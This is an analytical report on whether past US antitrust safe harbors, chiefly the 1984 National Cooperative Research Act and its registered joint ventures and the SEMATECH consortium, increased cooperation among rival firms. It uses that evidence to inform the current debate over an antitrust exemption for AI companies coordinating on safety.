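# Whether past antitrust safe harbors increased cooperation among rival firms

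## What an antitrust safe harbor does and how its effect can be measured

An antitrust safe harbor is a legal rule that removes or reduces the antitrust risk of a defined kind of cooperation among competing firms. The United States Congress has created several, including one for defense production that dates from the Korean War and later ones for joint exporting (1982), joint research (1984), television violence (1990) and sharing information about cyberattacks (2015). The reasoning was much the same each time. Rivals would do something useful together if they did not fear a lawsuit. It is hard to establish whether rivals then cooperated more than they would have without the safe harbor.

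Parts of the AI industry now want an antitrust safe harbor. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some forms of coordination to slow AI development are "legally challenging" and need government support. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, as Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. But OpenAI's policy chief said his company needed no antitrust waiver to work on safety with Anthropic and Google, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. These positions may be compatible, since one concerns the pace of development and the other concerns safety work in general, but they leave it unclear how much cooperation the law prevents. The closest evidence is what firms in other industries did when Congress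 gave them relief.

### What antitrust law forbids, and who can sue

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade." Read literally, that would cover an ordinary business partnership, because the partners stop competing with each other. The Supreme Court therefore held long ago that the act reaches only unreasonable restraints, as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains in its guide to the antitrust laws. Most of the legal risk of cooperation comes from how a court decides what is unreasonable.

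Under the per se rule, courts treat price fixing, bid rigging, the division of markets and bare agreements to limit output as illegal without examining their effects. Defendants cannot justify such agreements by showing that their prices were fair or their motives good. Most other agreements among competitors come under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. The court looks at the nature of the restraint, its history and the firms' reasons for adopting it. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, traces this approach to a 1918 Supreme Court decision. The inquiry is slow and expensive, and a firm cannot be sure in advance how it will end.

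The wording of an agreement can decide which test applies. Holland & Knight contrast a joint promise by AI companies to slow down with a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. Even if the companies and motive were the same, a court might treat the joint slowdown as a bare limit on output.

Under the rule of reason, courts weigh an arrangement's benefits to competition, so a public benefit such as safety does not count by itself. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Firms that cooperate to improve safety therefore have a stronger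 defense if they can show that the arrangement also helps competition, for instance by producing a better product or research that none of them would pay for alone.

Several parties can bring an antitrust case. The Justice Department can sue in civil court or prosecute, though it usually reserves prosecution for intentional and clear violations such as price fixing. According to the FTC's guide, a corporation faces a fine of up to $100 million, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is larger, and an individual faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. The FTC brings civil cases under its own statute, which covers everything the Sherman Act covers and somewhat more. State attorneys general can sue in federal court on behalf of consumers in their states, according to FindLaw's *Antitrust Enforcement and The Consumer*. Most states also have their own antitrust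 laws, which closely parallel the federal ones.

Private plaintiffs injured by a violation, such as customers, suppliers or excluded rivals, can also sue for treble damages (three times the proven loss), legal fees and a court order against the practice. FindLaw's *Executive Summary Of The Antitrust Laws* says that treble damages and the cost of defending such suits often deter firms far more than the threat of prosecution. This is a practitioner's impression rather than a measurement, but it helps explain why Congress cut damages in 1984. The risk of private suits also means that an assurance from federal officials covers only part of what worries a cautious company lawyer.

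### Forms of relief, from strongest to weakest

People in this debate use "exemption," "waiver" and "safe harbor" loosely. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq about AI safety cooperation, exemptions, safe harbors and guidance should not be treated as interchangeable because they give different degrees of protection. In this report, "safe harbor" is the general term, and the forms it covers differ in whom they bind.

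An **exemption** is the strongest kind of safe harbor. Congress declares by statute that antitrust law does not apply to certain conduct, which binds federal agencies, courts and private plaintiffs. It also binds the states if the statute expressly covers state antitrust law. A firm that plainly qualifies can ask a court to dismiss a suit before anyone argues about markets or effects. But courts read exemptions narrowly, and ordinary antitrust law applies to any conduct outside the statute. Congress can also let an exemption lapse. The 2015 cybersecurity act, which exempts the sharing of threat information, was originally set to expire in September 2025. Congress has since extended it only through December 11, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. If an exemption lapses, agencies cannot create a new one by interpreting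 the law.

A **statutory defense** can protect nearly as well, but only after someone has sued and the defendant has proved that it qualifies. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act works this way, although lawyers often call it an exemption. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* explains that participants in a government-sponsored voluntary agreement can defeat an antitrust suit if they kept to the agreement's terms and did not act for the purpose of violating antitrust law. Courts must honor the defense in both government and private cases. It is available only after the Attorney General, having consulted the FTC's chair, finds that the agreement is necessary for national defense and that no less restrictive arrangement would reasonably serve that purpose. A firm still bears the cost of litigation and the risk of failing to prove its defense,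 and no published court decision addresses how far the protection extends.

Under **single damages**, a plaintiff can still sue and win but recovers only the proven loss, for example $20 million instead of the $60 million that treble damages would bring. This is the main benefit of registering under the 1984 research act. According to the Justice Department manual's chapter on the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (the act's name since an amendment that year), a party to the venture notifies the department and the FTC of the members and the project's purpose within 90 days after the members sign a written agreement. The department then publishes a short notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. The limit on damages binds the courts, but it covers only conduct within the scope of the notification, and members must file again within 90 days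 of changing the venture's activities or membership. The agencies keep their full power to sue. Department staff also check each notification for antitrust problems that might merit an inquiry, which gives firms that fear one some reason not to register.

The 1984 research act also contains two protections that require no filing. Courts must judge the ventures it covers under the rule of reason, and a venture that wins a damages suit may be able to recover its legal fees. A firm can therefore benefit from the act without appearing in its register.

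**Justice Department review of a proposed project** is weaker still, because no statute changes the firm's liability. Firms describe their plan, and the department states in a business review letter whether it currently intends to challenge it. In July 2020, for example, the department wrote that Avanci's platform for licensing 5G wireless patents was "unlikely to harm competition." The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. In practice, such a letter restrains only the agency that wrote it, and only while the agency keeps to its stated position. States and private plaintiffs can still sue. Firms still benefit because the letter addresses their own plan, so they do not have to guess how general language applies to them.

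**Agency guidance** tells businesses in general what the enforcement agencies are unlikely to challenge. Mondaq's article on AI cooperation notes that judges may find guidance persuasive in private and state cases, but it binds neither judges nor plaintiffs. The agencies can also withdraw it. From 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC had guidelines on cooperation among competitors, under which they generally left alone projects whose participants together held no more than 20 percent of each affected market. Agreements that were illegal per se never qualified. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew the guidelines without a replacement, arguing that they risked creating safe harbors with no basis in the antitrust statutes. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research and advocacy group that wants the guidelines back, replied that they had never granted immunity and had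 only told firms where the agencies would focus enforcement. Both descriptions can be true, because a company may rely on a stated enforcement policy as if it were law and then have no immunity to claim in court when the policy changes.

When deciding whether to use a safe harbor, a firm considers what it requires as well as how much protection it gives. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says that the existing routes for AI companies come with "different degrees of protection and oversight," and the same is true of the older laws. Section 708 protects more than the 1984 research act does, but it requires a finding by the Attorney General and, usually, public meetings and a published agreement. The 1984 act requires only a short form, so some firms will prefer it despite its weaker protection.

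If firms barely responded to a law that limited their liability to single damages but still left them open to suit, that is not evidence of how they would respond to a full exemption.

### Uptake, total cooperation and additional cooperation

People arguing over whether a safe harbor "worked" often confuse three quantities. Uptake is the number of firms or projects that register under, sign or join the scheme. Total cooperation is all cooperation of the relevant kind, inside or outside the scheme. Additional cooperation is the part of that total that would not have happened without the safe harbor. Uptake is usually the easiest to find because someone keeps a list, but a legislator considering a new safe harbor needs to know about additional cooperation, which cannot be found on any list.

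Suppose ten firms have already begun a joint research project when Congress offers single damages to anyone who registers. All ten register, but they would have carried on the same way if Congress had done nothing. Uptake is ten, but additional cooperation is zero because total cooperation hasn't changed. The firms benefit because a lawsuit would now cost them less, but the public gets no additional research.

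The actual filing rules make this kind of case hard to detect. Firms may file under the 1984 research act up to 90 days after they sign, so a registration can record a decision that the members have already made. The act may still have influenced that decision, since the members may have signed because they knew they could file, but the register would look the same in both cases. An effect can also be missing from the register altogether. A venture that went ahead because of the automatic rule of reason, but never filed, would count as additional cooperation and add nothing to uptake.

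Comparing total cooperation, registered or not, before and after the law measures the law's effect only if cooperation would otherwise have stayed flat. Let *B* be the amount before the law, *A* the amount after it, and *N* the amount that would have occurred in the later period if Congress had never acted. The comparison gives *A* − *B*, but the additional cooperation is *A* − *N*. If research was becoming more expensive and firms were already turning to partners to share the cost, *N* is larger than *B* and the comparison overstates the law's effect. If a recession would have cut cooperation, *N* is smaller than *B* and the comparison understates the effect. Researchers often lack a good figure for *B*, because the register they count from begins with the law.

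Researchers can't observe *N*, so they have to estimate it. One way is to follow similar firms that the law did not cover, in another industry or country, and assume that cooperation among the covered firms would have followed the same trend without the law. This fails if something else, such as a new subsidy, affected only one of the groups. Another way is to ask the participants what they would have done. They know their own plans best, but firms that want to keep a legal protection have a reason to say they couldn't have cooperated without it. Even a sound estimate doesn't show whether the extra cooperation was desirable, since a safe harbor can also protect collusion.

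People who argue that antitrust law is suppressing useful work face the same difficulty. ICLE contends that most of the harm from legal uncertainty lies in projects that firms narrow, delay or abandon, and these leave little trace. That claim is plausible but hard to disprove. One of ICLE's examples is a joint safety evaluation in 2025 by OpenAI and Anthropic, which covered only models already released to the public. ICLE cites an analysis in the legal publication *Lawfare* suggesting that antitrust concerns may constrain joint work on unreleased models. But each company also has a commercial reason to keep an unreleased model away from its closest rival, and no change in the law would remove that reason.

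## The 1984 research act and the rise and fall of registered joint ventures

In the early 1980s, American companies complained that antitrust law kept them from useful joint research, and Congress responded with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984. This safe harbor has an unusually long public record because the government publishes a dated notice for each venture that registers, and economists have counted the notices from 1985 on. The yearly count rose to a peak in 1995, then fell by almost three quarters in three years.

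### Why Congress acted

American productivity growth had slowed, and high-technology firms were losing ground to foreign rivals, especially Japanese ones. *An Econometric Analysis of Trends in Research Joint Venture Activity* (Link, Paton and Siegel, 2001) quotes a House of Representatives report from November 1983, which claimed that the United States had generated about 75 percent of the world's technology a decade earlier, now generated about 50 percent, and might generate only 30 percent in another ten years. Such shares seem hard to measure, but they show how alarmed legislators were.

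A second House report, from April 1984, made the economic case that companies doing research together avoid paying twice for the same work, share scarce technical staff, and can afford projects too large for one of them. It added that foreign competitors had already learned this. Wright's *The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984* reports that both houses passed the bill unanimously and that its sponsors meant it to remove uncertainty about the antitrust standard for joint research.

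Federal enforcement had already softened before the 1984 act. Antitrust policy was hostile to joint research through much of the 1960s and 1970s, according to *Collaborative R&D* in Issues in Science and Technology, but the Justice Department issued more lenient guidelines in 1980 after a review under President Carter. The act therefore changed less than a comparison with the 1960s would suggest, but it still mattered to company lawyers because the guidelines did not stop private suits for treble damages.

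Congress came to doubt that antitrust law had ever been a serious obstacle. The findings of U.S. Congress' *National Cooperative Production Amendments of 1993* (1993) state that the antitrust laws "may have been mistakenly perceived to inhibit" cooperation that helps competition. A statute can still increase cooperation if the fear it addresses is mistaken, because mistaken fears also stop projects. But the benefit of registering should then shrink as lawyers learn that joint research rarely leads to a lawsuit, so a fall in registrations could mean that firms had become less afraid.

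### Which protections require a filing

Section 3 of the amended statute, the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, contains the automatic rule of reason. The rule applies to suits under federal antitrust law and similar state laws, and it requires courts to consider all relevant effects on competition, including competition in research.

Link and colleagues list the rule of reason as one of two benefits that firms obtain by filing, but the statute does not require firms to file to receive it. The register therefore records only the demand for the other benefit, single damages.

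For ventures that file, section 4 limits what private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can recover under federal law, and what anyone can recover under state law. A successful plaintiff still receives legal costs and, unless the court finds it unjust, interest from the earliest provable date of injury, so a losing venture pays somewhat more than the plaintiff's loss. The limit covers only claims filed after the notification takes effect, which happens when the notice appears in the *Federal Register*, or 30 days after the venture files if the government has not published it by then.

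Filing costs little money but reveals some information. The published notice names the members and describes the field of work in general terms, so rivals can see who is working together. The agencies must keep the rest of the filing confidential, and the members may read the notice before publication and withdraw the filing. A venture that withdraws its filing is still judged under the rule of reason but loses the limit on damages.

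The rule on legal fees gives defendants only limited help. A plaintiff who substantially wins recovers its fees, but a venture that substantially wins recovers them only if the suit, or the plaintiff's conduct of it, was frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation or in bad faith.

The statute defines a joint venture broadly, as activity by "two or more persons" for purposes such as experiments, prototype testing, or the exchange of research information. The members do not have to be competitors, so a manufacturer can register with its supplier, or a company with a university. Of the 913 ventures that registered from 1985 through 2003, 15 percent included an American university and 12 percent a federal laboratory, according to *Research and Development*, a chapter of the federal statistical volume *Science and Engineering Indicators*. There were therefore more registrations than research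 projects among rivals.

The act does not cover some conduct, even if the members call it research, and ordinary antitrust law still applies to it. Members may not exchange prices, costs or sales figures unless the venture reasonably needs them, and they may not divide markets. They also may not restrict each other's outside research, except as needed to stop a member from misusing the venture's secrets or results.

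### Production in 1993 and standards in 2004

The 1984 act covered research and development. By the early 1990s, according to *Encouraging Production Joint Ventures* (1992), a number of academics and business leaders thought this was too narrow and wanted Congress to relax the law for joint production and even for distribution and marketing. In June 1993 Congress extended the act to joint production but not to marketing, except for distributing a venture's own output among its members.

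Firms that produce together can limit output more easily than firms that only do research together, so Congress added conditions for production ventures. A production venture gets single damages only if its main facilities are in the United States and the companies controlling its members are American or come from countries whose antitrust law treats American firms as well as their own. The act covers the pooling of existing plants only if members use them to make a new product or apply a new technology. The 1993 amendments also told courts to consider worldwide capacity where appropriate, which helps a venture that is large in the United States but small in the world market.

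In the same law, Congress ordered a series of reports to learn how the act affected American competitiveness. For six years, the Attorney General was to send Congress a yearly list of registered ventures and any government antitrust cases against them, and a report every three years on the technologies that production ventures pursued and how American industry was faring in them. Congress did not ask for a comparison with unregistered ventures or with the years before 1984, so the Attorney General could meet every requirement without showing whether the act had increased cooperation.

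The 2004 extension covers standards bodies, which write the voluntary technical specifications that many firms in an industry follow. To qualify, a body must work by consensus and have open procedures, a balance of interests and a right of appeal. Its conduct is then automatically judged under the rule of reason, and it faces only single damages if it files within 90 days of starting work on a standard. But the extension removed little of the risk for rival firms that cooperate on standards, because the statute expressly excludes the parties taking part in the body. A manufacturer whose engineers help to write a standard that benefits its business can still owe treble damages.

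*Antitrust Advantages to Joint Ventures*, a law-journal article from 1997 or later, noted that the 1984 act had "not been tested and applied" in the courts. That could mean that registered ventures were harmless, that the act discouraged plaintiffs, or that joint research had never attracted many suits, in which case the limit to single damages protected firms against a rare event.

### The count of registrations

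Most of the available counts come from one database, which the economist Albert Link compiled from the *Federal Register* notices. The table's yearly figures for 1994 to 2003 come from Science and Engineering Indicators' *Industrial technology alliances registered under National Cooperative Research and Production Act* (2006). The totals for the years before and after that period are calculated by subtraction, using the 913 ventures registered through 2003 and the 1,046 registered through 2012. *Collaborative R&D and the National Research Joint Venture Database* (Link 2021) gives the 1,046 figure.

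| Period | New registrations |
|---|---|
| 1985–1993 (nine years) | 389, about 43 a year |
| 1994 | 63 |
| 1995 | 115 |
| 1996 | 97 |
| 1997 | 45 |
| 1998 | 31 |
| 1999 | 50 |
| 2000 | 45 |
| 2001 | 26 |
| 2002 | 30 |
| 2003 | 22 |
| 2004–2012 (nine years) | 133, about 15 a year |

The sources disagree about the early years. The table implies 452 registrations from 1985 through 1994, while *Issues in Science and Technology* gives 575 joint ventures for the same decade. The sources agree more closely for the later years. *Barriers Inhibiting Industry from Partnering with Universities* (Hall, Link and Scott, 2000) counts 741 registrations by the end of 1998, one more than the table implies. The disagreement does not change the finding that registrations peaked and then fell.

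The *Federal Register* carried 7 notices in January 1985 and 22 in February, after which the monthly number averaged about five for several years, according to Link and colleagues. They attribute the early spike to a backlog of collaborations that predated 1985. The statute's deadlines support this interpretation. Ventures that already existed when the act took effect on October 11, 1984, had 90 days to file, until January 9, 1985. The government then had 30 days to publish, which puts the last of these notices in early February. Many of the first firms to use the act were thus registering projects they had agreed on before it existed. For these projects, the act did not increase cooperation, unless some of the firms had agreed to collaborate because they expected the bill to pass.

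Registrations peaked at 115 in 1995 and had fallen to 31 by 1998. Between 1994 and 1995, the number of new ventures rose in several industries, from 15 to 31 in electrical equipment, from 6 to 15 in petroleum and coal products, from 3 to 11 in computers and electronics, and from 3 to 9 in chemicals. Because these industries are unrelated, the cause was probably something they shared, such as federal policy or the state of the economy.

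Government processing delays caused some of the fluctuation in registrations. The Justice Department unit that handles the notices closed from July to November 1995 while the department reorganized it. In December, after it reopened, 24 notices appeared, more than in any other month between 1985 and 1998. A furlough of federal employees then interrupted publication again. Some ventures that filed in 1995 may therefore appear in the count for 1996, but a delay of a few months cannot explain why registrations stayed low for years afterward.

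*Science and Engineering Indicators* calls trends in the database "illustrative only" because the register was never meant to count all cooperation. In 2003, 22 ventures registered, while a separate database of publicly announced technology alliances worldwide reached a record 695.

### A statistical model of the filings

Link and colleagues considered three explanations that others might offer for the collapse in registrations: that the act's incentives were no longer strong enough, that firms had found joint research too hard to manage, and that joint ventures had stopped being an effective way to organize research. They then tested whether outside economic conditions could explain the pattern instead.

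They used the number of new notices in each month from March 1985 to December 1998, which makes 166 observations. They dropped January and February 1985 because of the spike. Monthly notices are small whole numbers, so an ordinary regression, which can predict negative or fractional ventures, suits them badly. The usual starting point for such data is the Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of the count equals its average. The notices were more erratic than that, so the three economists used a negative binomial model, a generalization of the Poisson that allows a larger variance. The model can be written as

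ln(λ) = β₀ + β₁(trade) + β₂(development) + β₃(business cycle) + β₄(mergers) + two paperwork terms,

where λ is the expected number of notices in a month. The paperwork terms account for the closure of 1995 and the furlough. The trade variable is the American trade balance in advanced technology products, which stands in for the competitive position of US firms. Development is the share of industry-funded research spending that goes to development, as opposed to basic and applied research. The business cycle variable is an index of industrial production, and mergers is the yearly number of mergers and acquisitions.

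| Variable | Expected sign | Estimate (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Trade balance in advanced technology | negative | −0.040 (0.007) |
| Share of research spending on development | positive | 0.119 (0.050) |
| Industrial production | negative | 0.031 (0.013) |
| Mergers and acquisitions | negative | −0.407 (0.123) |

The model predicts the logarithm of the expected number of filings, so each coefficient translates into a percentage change. If the share of research spending that goes to development rises by one percentage point, expected filings rise by about 13 percent. The economists infer that firms use joint ventures in place of their own basic research. A one-unit improvement in the trade balance is associated with about 4 percent fewer filings, but the paper does not give the unit, so the sign is more informative than the size.

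The main finding is that firms registered more ventures when the American trade position in high technology was weaker, as one would expect if they team up with domestic rivals against a common foreign threat. Another possible reason, according to the paper, is that firms under foreign pressure expect the government to go easier on them. Registrations also rose in good economic times, although the economists had expected firms to turn to partners when they were short of money.

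These estimates are less solid than 166 monthly observations suggest. The figures for development spending and mergers are annual, so each series has only 14 separate values, repeated for every month of the year. Standard tests also could not rule out that development spending, industrial production and mergers drifted over the period without returning to a fixed level, and series that drift can appear related by accident. The trade balance is monthly and passed the tests, and its coefficient stayed negative and significant in every version of the model. But once the model allowed for a change in the early 1990s, the effects of development spending and the business cycle were no longer statistically significant. The effect of mergers was significant in only some versions, and when the economists estimated the two periods separately, it was significant only before the change.

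The paper concludes that the act was "fulfilling one of its intentions," because firms were using joint ventures to respond to foreign competition. The evidence does not establish this. Firms under foreign pressure may well have formed the same ventures without the act, and the data cannot be used to check because they start in 1985, after the act passed. The model also does not separate the decision to form a venture from the decision to register it, although the paper draws that distinction in a footnote.

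### The break of December 1991 and the federal grants

The economists also asked whether the relationship between filings and economic conditions had changed at some point, and considered three events that might have changed it. The Advanced Technology Program, which gave federal research grants to companies, made its first awards in March 1991. Bill Clinton won the presidential election in November 1992, which might have led firms to expect stricter antitrust enforcement and seek protection. Congress extended the act to production in June 1993.

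The economists used the Brown-Durbin-Evans test, which locates a change from the data, instead of picking one of these dates to test. It re-estimates the model as each month is added and records the error in its prediction for that month. If the relationship is stable, the running total of the squared errors grows at a steady rate. Straying too far from that path indicates a change. The test found a statistically significant break in December 1991. Of the three events, only the grant program had begun by then, so the economists attributed the break to the grants.

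The program could have had such an effect because its rules favored joint projects. Congress had created it in 1988 to speed up the development of broadly useful technologies that were still some way from the market. Through fiscal 2004 it supported 768 projects worth $4.37 billion, about half of it from the companies and other participants. Hall and colleagues explain that a company applying alone could receive at most $2 million over three years, while a joint venture could receive up to half of its direct costs for five years. These rules gave a firm with an expensive project a concrete reason to find a partner, whereas the limit to single damages would help it only if someone sued and won.

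After the break, filings also became far more sensitive to the trade balance. When Link and colleagues estimated the model separately for each period, a one-unit improvement in the trade balance went with about 7 percent fewer filings before the break (a coefficient of −0.070) and 54 percent fewer after it (−0.769). They thought the grants had made firms more responsive to foreign competition. They suggest three ways this could have happened: the program paid for joint work directly, it signaled that Washington would support such work beyond the protection in the 1984 act, and firms that received a grant for one joint project went on to start others on their own.

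This is an inference by elimination from a list of three, and anything else that changed around the end of 1991 would fit the date equally well. The model uses monthly totals, so it cannot show whether the ventures that registered after 1991 were the ones with grants. The test also reacts to changes in how erratic the data are, not only to changes in the underlying relationship. The paper's results show that the notices became much more erratic in the second period, which may account for some of the break. The timing of the grant variable is also unclear, because the text starts it after December 1991 and a note to the results starts it in March 1991.

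The explanation of the later collapse is weaker still. The program's budget fell from $512 million in 1995 to $212 million in 1998, while registrations were also falling, and the paper gives this as one of two likely causes. But the model contains no budget figures. Its variable for the program switches on when the grants begin and stays on through 1998, so the model cannot test the effect of the cuts. The other proposed cause is the recovery of American firms, whose share of world high-technology markets rose from 29.2 percent in 1994 to 37.5 percent in 1998. That fits the trade result, although the model does not use market share as its measure.

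Later years loosely fit the grant explanation. The program received $177 million in fiscal 2004, $140 million in 2005 and $79 million in 2006, and the administration requested nothing for 2007, according to *Research and Development* and the Congressional Research Service (2006). Congress then replaced it with the Technology Innovation Program, as *Technology Linkages* reports. Registrations averaged about 15 a year from 2004 through 2012. The decline in both funding and registrations is weak evidence that one caused the other, especially since firms may also have been losing interest in registering for other reasons.

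Of the three events, the 1993 extension is the most relevant to whether safe harbors increase cooperation, because it is the only one that changed the safe harbor itself and the series covers the years before and after it. The test did not find a break there, which counts somewhat, but not heavily, against the idea that legal protection was driving registrations. The extension added production ventures but did nothing new for firms that only wanted to do research together, so even a useful change might have had little effect on the total. Registrations did climb from 63 in 1994 to 115 in 1995, but the grant budget also peaked in 1995, so the series cannot show how much of the rise came from the new law and how much from the grants.

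This evidence covers only the number of ventures. A notice from two firms sharing a laboratory bench counts the same as one from twenty firms spending hundreds of millions of dollars, and Link and colleagues had no data on the ventures' resources or results. The amount of joint research could therefore have risen while registrations fell, or the reverse.

### Asking the firms

The register has no figures from before the act, so Link later asked participants what they would have done without it. He designed a survey in early 2014, obtained answers about 117 registered ventures, and analyzed them in his 2021 book. The chapter *Was the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 Successful?* separates projects that firms would have pursued without the act from those they would not have, and compares the patents from each group. This addresses additional cooperation directly, which no count of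 filings can do. The patent comparison also covers results, which matter because extra projects that produce nothing do little to justify a safe harbor.

This division implies that the act led to some of the registered projects but not others. There are reasons to be cautious about it. The 117 ventures are about 11 percent of the 1,046 in the database, and firms with successful projects may have been more likely to answer the survey. Some of the ventures began decades before the survey, so respondents had to recall an old decision and then imagine making it under a different law.

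The wording of the question also matters. Link describes the survey answers in one place as what firms would have done "in the absence of an RJV structure," meaning without a research joint venture, and in another as what they would have done without the act. These are different hypotheticals, because firms formed research ventures before 1984 and could form them afterward without registering. A manager might truthfully answer that the company would have dropped a project without a partner to share the cost, even though it might have signed the same agreement with that partner if Congress had never passed the act.

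## Whether registered ventures were new cooperation, existing cooperation or collusion

A registered venture may be one that its members would have formed anyway, or one that they started because of the act. The members may also have wanted a respectable reason to meet their competitors, and then used the meetings to fix prices. A venture can fit more than one of these descriptions. Evidence about which is most common has to come from outside the register, from the years before 1984 and from companies' research budgets and market shares.

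### Joint research without the safe harbor

Stockdale (1993) writes in *Antitrust and International Competitiveness* that commentators began to call for special antitrust treatment of joint research in the late 1970s. He cites a 1975 report on legal constraints on joint energy research, a 1980 National Research Council volume and several sets of congressional hearings. Executives' testimony at hearings can show that they were worried about antitrust law, but it is weak evidence of how many projects the worry stopped, because executives who want legal relief have a reason to exaggerate.

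Past enforcement gave companies some reason to worry, but not much. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large American car makers over their joint work on pollution controls, alleging that they had agreed to hold the equipment back, and the companies settled. The 1984 act would probably not protect such an agreement not to compete in research either. According to Sovinsky's *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, by 1993 the federal agencies had challenged joint production ventures only when the members also marketed the product together, even though joint production poses a greater risk to competition than joint research.

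Companies also feared private suits, though Stockdale considered the threat exaggerated. At least one registered venture was sued. The software company Addamax sued the Open Software Foundation, a consortium of computer companies. In 1998 a federal appeals court said the foundation's registration had "no direct importance" for the issues before it, as *Antitrust Advantages to Joint Ventures* notes.

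Congress did not extend the act to joint production until 1993, so earlier production ventures offer a rough test of how much the missing protection mattered. Stockdale, writing before the extension, argued that companies were already forming more and more of these ventures under ordinary antitrust law and needed no further relief, except possibly for ventures with substantial market power. That exception is large because it covers ventures among an industry's leading rivals, which have the most to fear from a lawsuit. The growth of production ventures also doesn't show how many more ventures companies would have formed with protection.

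Some rivals had organized large research ventures before the act. The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a consortium of American computer and chip companies, started work in Austin, Texas, in 1983, partly in answer to Japan's national computing projects. MCC registered once the act was in force, and its notice appeared in January 1985, during the early spike in filings. The act cannot explain the decision to start MCC, though it may have helped the consortium keep its members or take on riskier work. MCC also doesn't prove that other companies felt equally free to cooperate, because its founders may have been bolder than most or more alarmed by Japan.

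Many research alliances never entered the register. In 2003 the worldwide database of technology alliances recorded over 30 times as many new entries as the American register did. The database covers more countries and more kinds of agreement, but a gap that wide suggests that most alliances did not register. Sovinsky cites a survey of 4,182 technology alliances by a research institute in Maastricht, in which the most common motives were access to a market, complementary technologies, faster innovation and shared research. She also cites Hagedoorn, Link and Vonortas (2000), who found that differences in firms' size and the fit between their products influenced who took part. Neither list includes legal protection. One would expect this even if legal protection mattered, because a company forms an alliance for commercial reasons, not to limit the damages it might owe, and then considers whether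 the legal risk is tolerable.

Sovinsky attributes part of the growth in registrations before 1993 to managers becoming more willing, during the 1980s, to accept that their own companies had technological limits and needed partners. If so, joint research would have grown after 1984 even if Congress had not acted. A good share of the registered ventures would probably have existed anyway, but none of this evidence can show how large a share.

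### SEMATECH: legal protection and federal money together

Some useful research will probably not happen unless firms do it jointly, because the results leak to competitors. A firm that pays for research by itself collects only part of the benefit, so it tends to do too little. In a joint venture, the members commit to sharing the cost before there are any results to copy. Stockdale thought joint ventures would help most with basic research and with problems of limited commercial importance, such as those in health, safety and the environment.

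SEMATECH, short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology," is the best-known candidate for cooperation of this kind. Fourteen American chip makers formed it in 1987 and 1988, after Japanese producers had taken much of their market. Flamm and Wang recount in *SEMATECH Revisited* that a Defense Department advisory board had just warned that the industry's decline could become a national security problem. The department agreed to pay about half of SEMATECH's budget of roughly $200 million a year.

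*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that each member of the SEMATECH consortium paid 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members also sent about 220 of the consortium's 400 technical staff to Austin for 6 to 30 months. SEMATECH tested manufacturing equipment and passed on what it learned. It did not design or sell chips, and its members remained free to do their own research.

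The 1984 act had offered legal protection for almost three years before SEMATECH existed. The chip makers came together when the crisis was acute and the government was willing to pay half, so the act was evidently not enough by itself. It may still have been necessary, because fourteen competitors, including IBM, Intel and Motorola, would have been an attractive target for a treble-damages suit, and their lawyers might have objected to the plan without the act.

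Irwin and Klenow examined whether SEMATECH raised or lowered its members' research spending. They reasoned that members would spend more in total if the consortium committed them to research that also benefited other firms, and less if it mainly let them share results and stop repeating each other's work.

Two economists studied 71 companies classified as chip makers, 6 of them SEMATECH members, using data from 1970 to 1993. After 1987, average research spending rose from 10.5 to 11.4 percent of sales among members and from 7.4 to 11.3 percent among the other firms. The economists then ran a regression that controlled for lasting differences between firms, industry-wide conditions in each year, a firm's age and its research spending the year before. Membership was associated with a reduction of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points in research spending as a share of sales, relative to non-members.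 They took 1.4 points as a typical value, which comes to about $300 million a year when applied to the $20.7 billion that the members in their sample sold in 1991.

In their model, a member can spend less without having less useful research. Suppose 14 equal members each pay in $1 and the government matches it. The consortium then does $28 of research, and every member can use all of it. Let θ be the amount of a member's own research that $1 of consortium research replaces. Each member can cut its own research by 28θ dollars, so its total spending, including the $1 contribution, falls by 28θ − 1. A fall of 1.4 percent of sales, with dues of 1 percent of sales, implies that θ is about 0.09, so each consortium dollar replaced about nine cents of a member's own research. Members still saved money because the consortium did $28 of research for every dollar each of them paid.

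The same formula gives a rough estimate of what the federal money was worth. Without the match, the consortium would do $14 of research for each dollar a member contributed, and at the same θ the member would save about 20 cents on that dollar instead of $1.40. This calculation is only illustrative, because members differed in size and the cap on dues let the largest pay less than 1 percent of sales. But it suggests that the subsidy could make a marginal arrangement clearly profitable, while a limit on damages would do so only for a firm that thought a lawsuit fairly likely.

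Flamm and Wang later obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the published results. The columns for research as a share of sales and as a share of assets were swapped, and they calculated −0.01 for one estimate published as −1.04. The 71 companies were also a poor comparison group, because only 11 were broad-based chip manufacturers like the SEMATECH members and 12 did not make semiconductors. When Flamm and Wang kept only the broad-based manufacturers, the estimates were still negative but no longer statistically significant. Adding more firms and extending the data to 1998 produced larger reductions in some versions, with very large margins of error. The $300 million figure is therefore best read as a rough guess, although the sign is probably right.

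The interpretation of a fall in research spending is also disputed. Sharing research can raise spending as well as lower it. If two firms split the cost of preliminary work that each would otherwise do alone, a later project that neither could justify may become worthwhile. Firms that jointly decide how much research to do may also choose to do less, especially when little of the benefit leaks to others. A fall in spending is therefore consistent with both efficient sharing and an agreement between rivals to compete less hard in research, and the spending figures alone cannot distinguish them.

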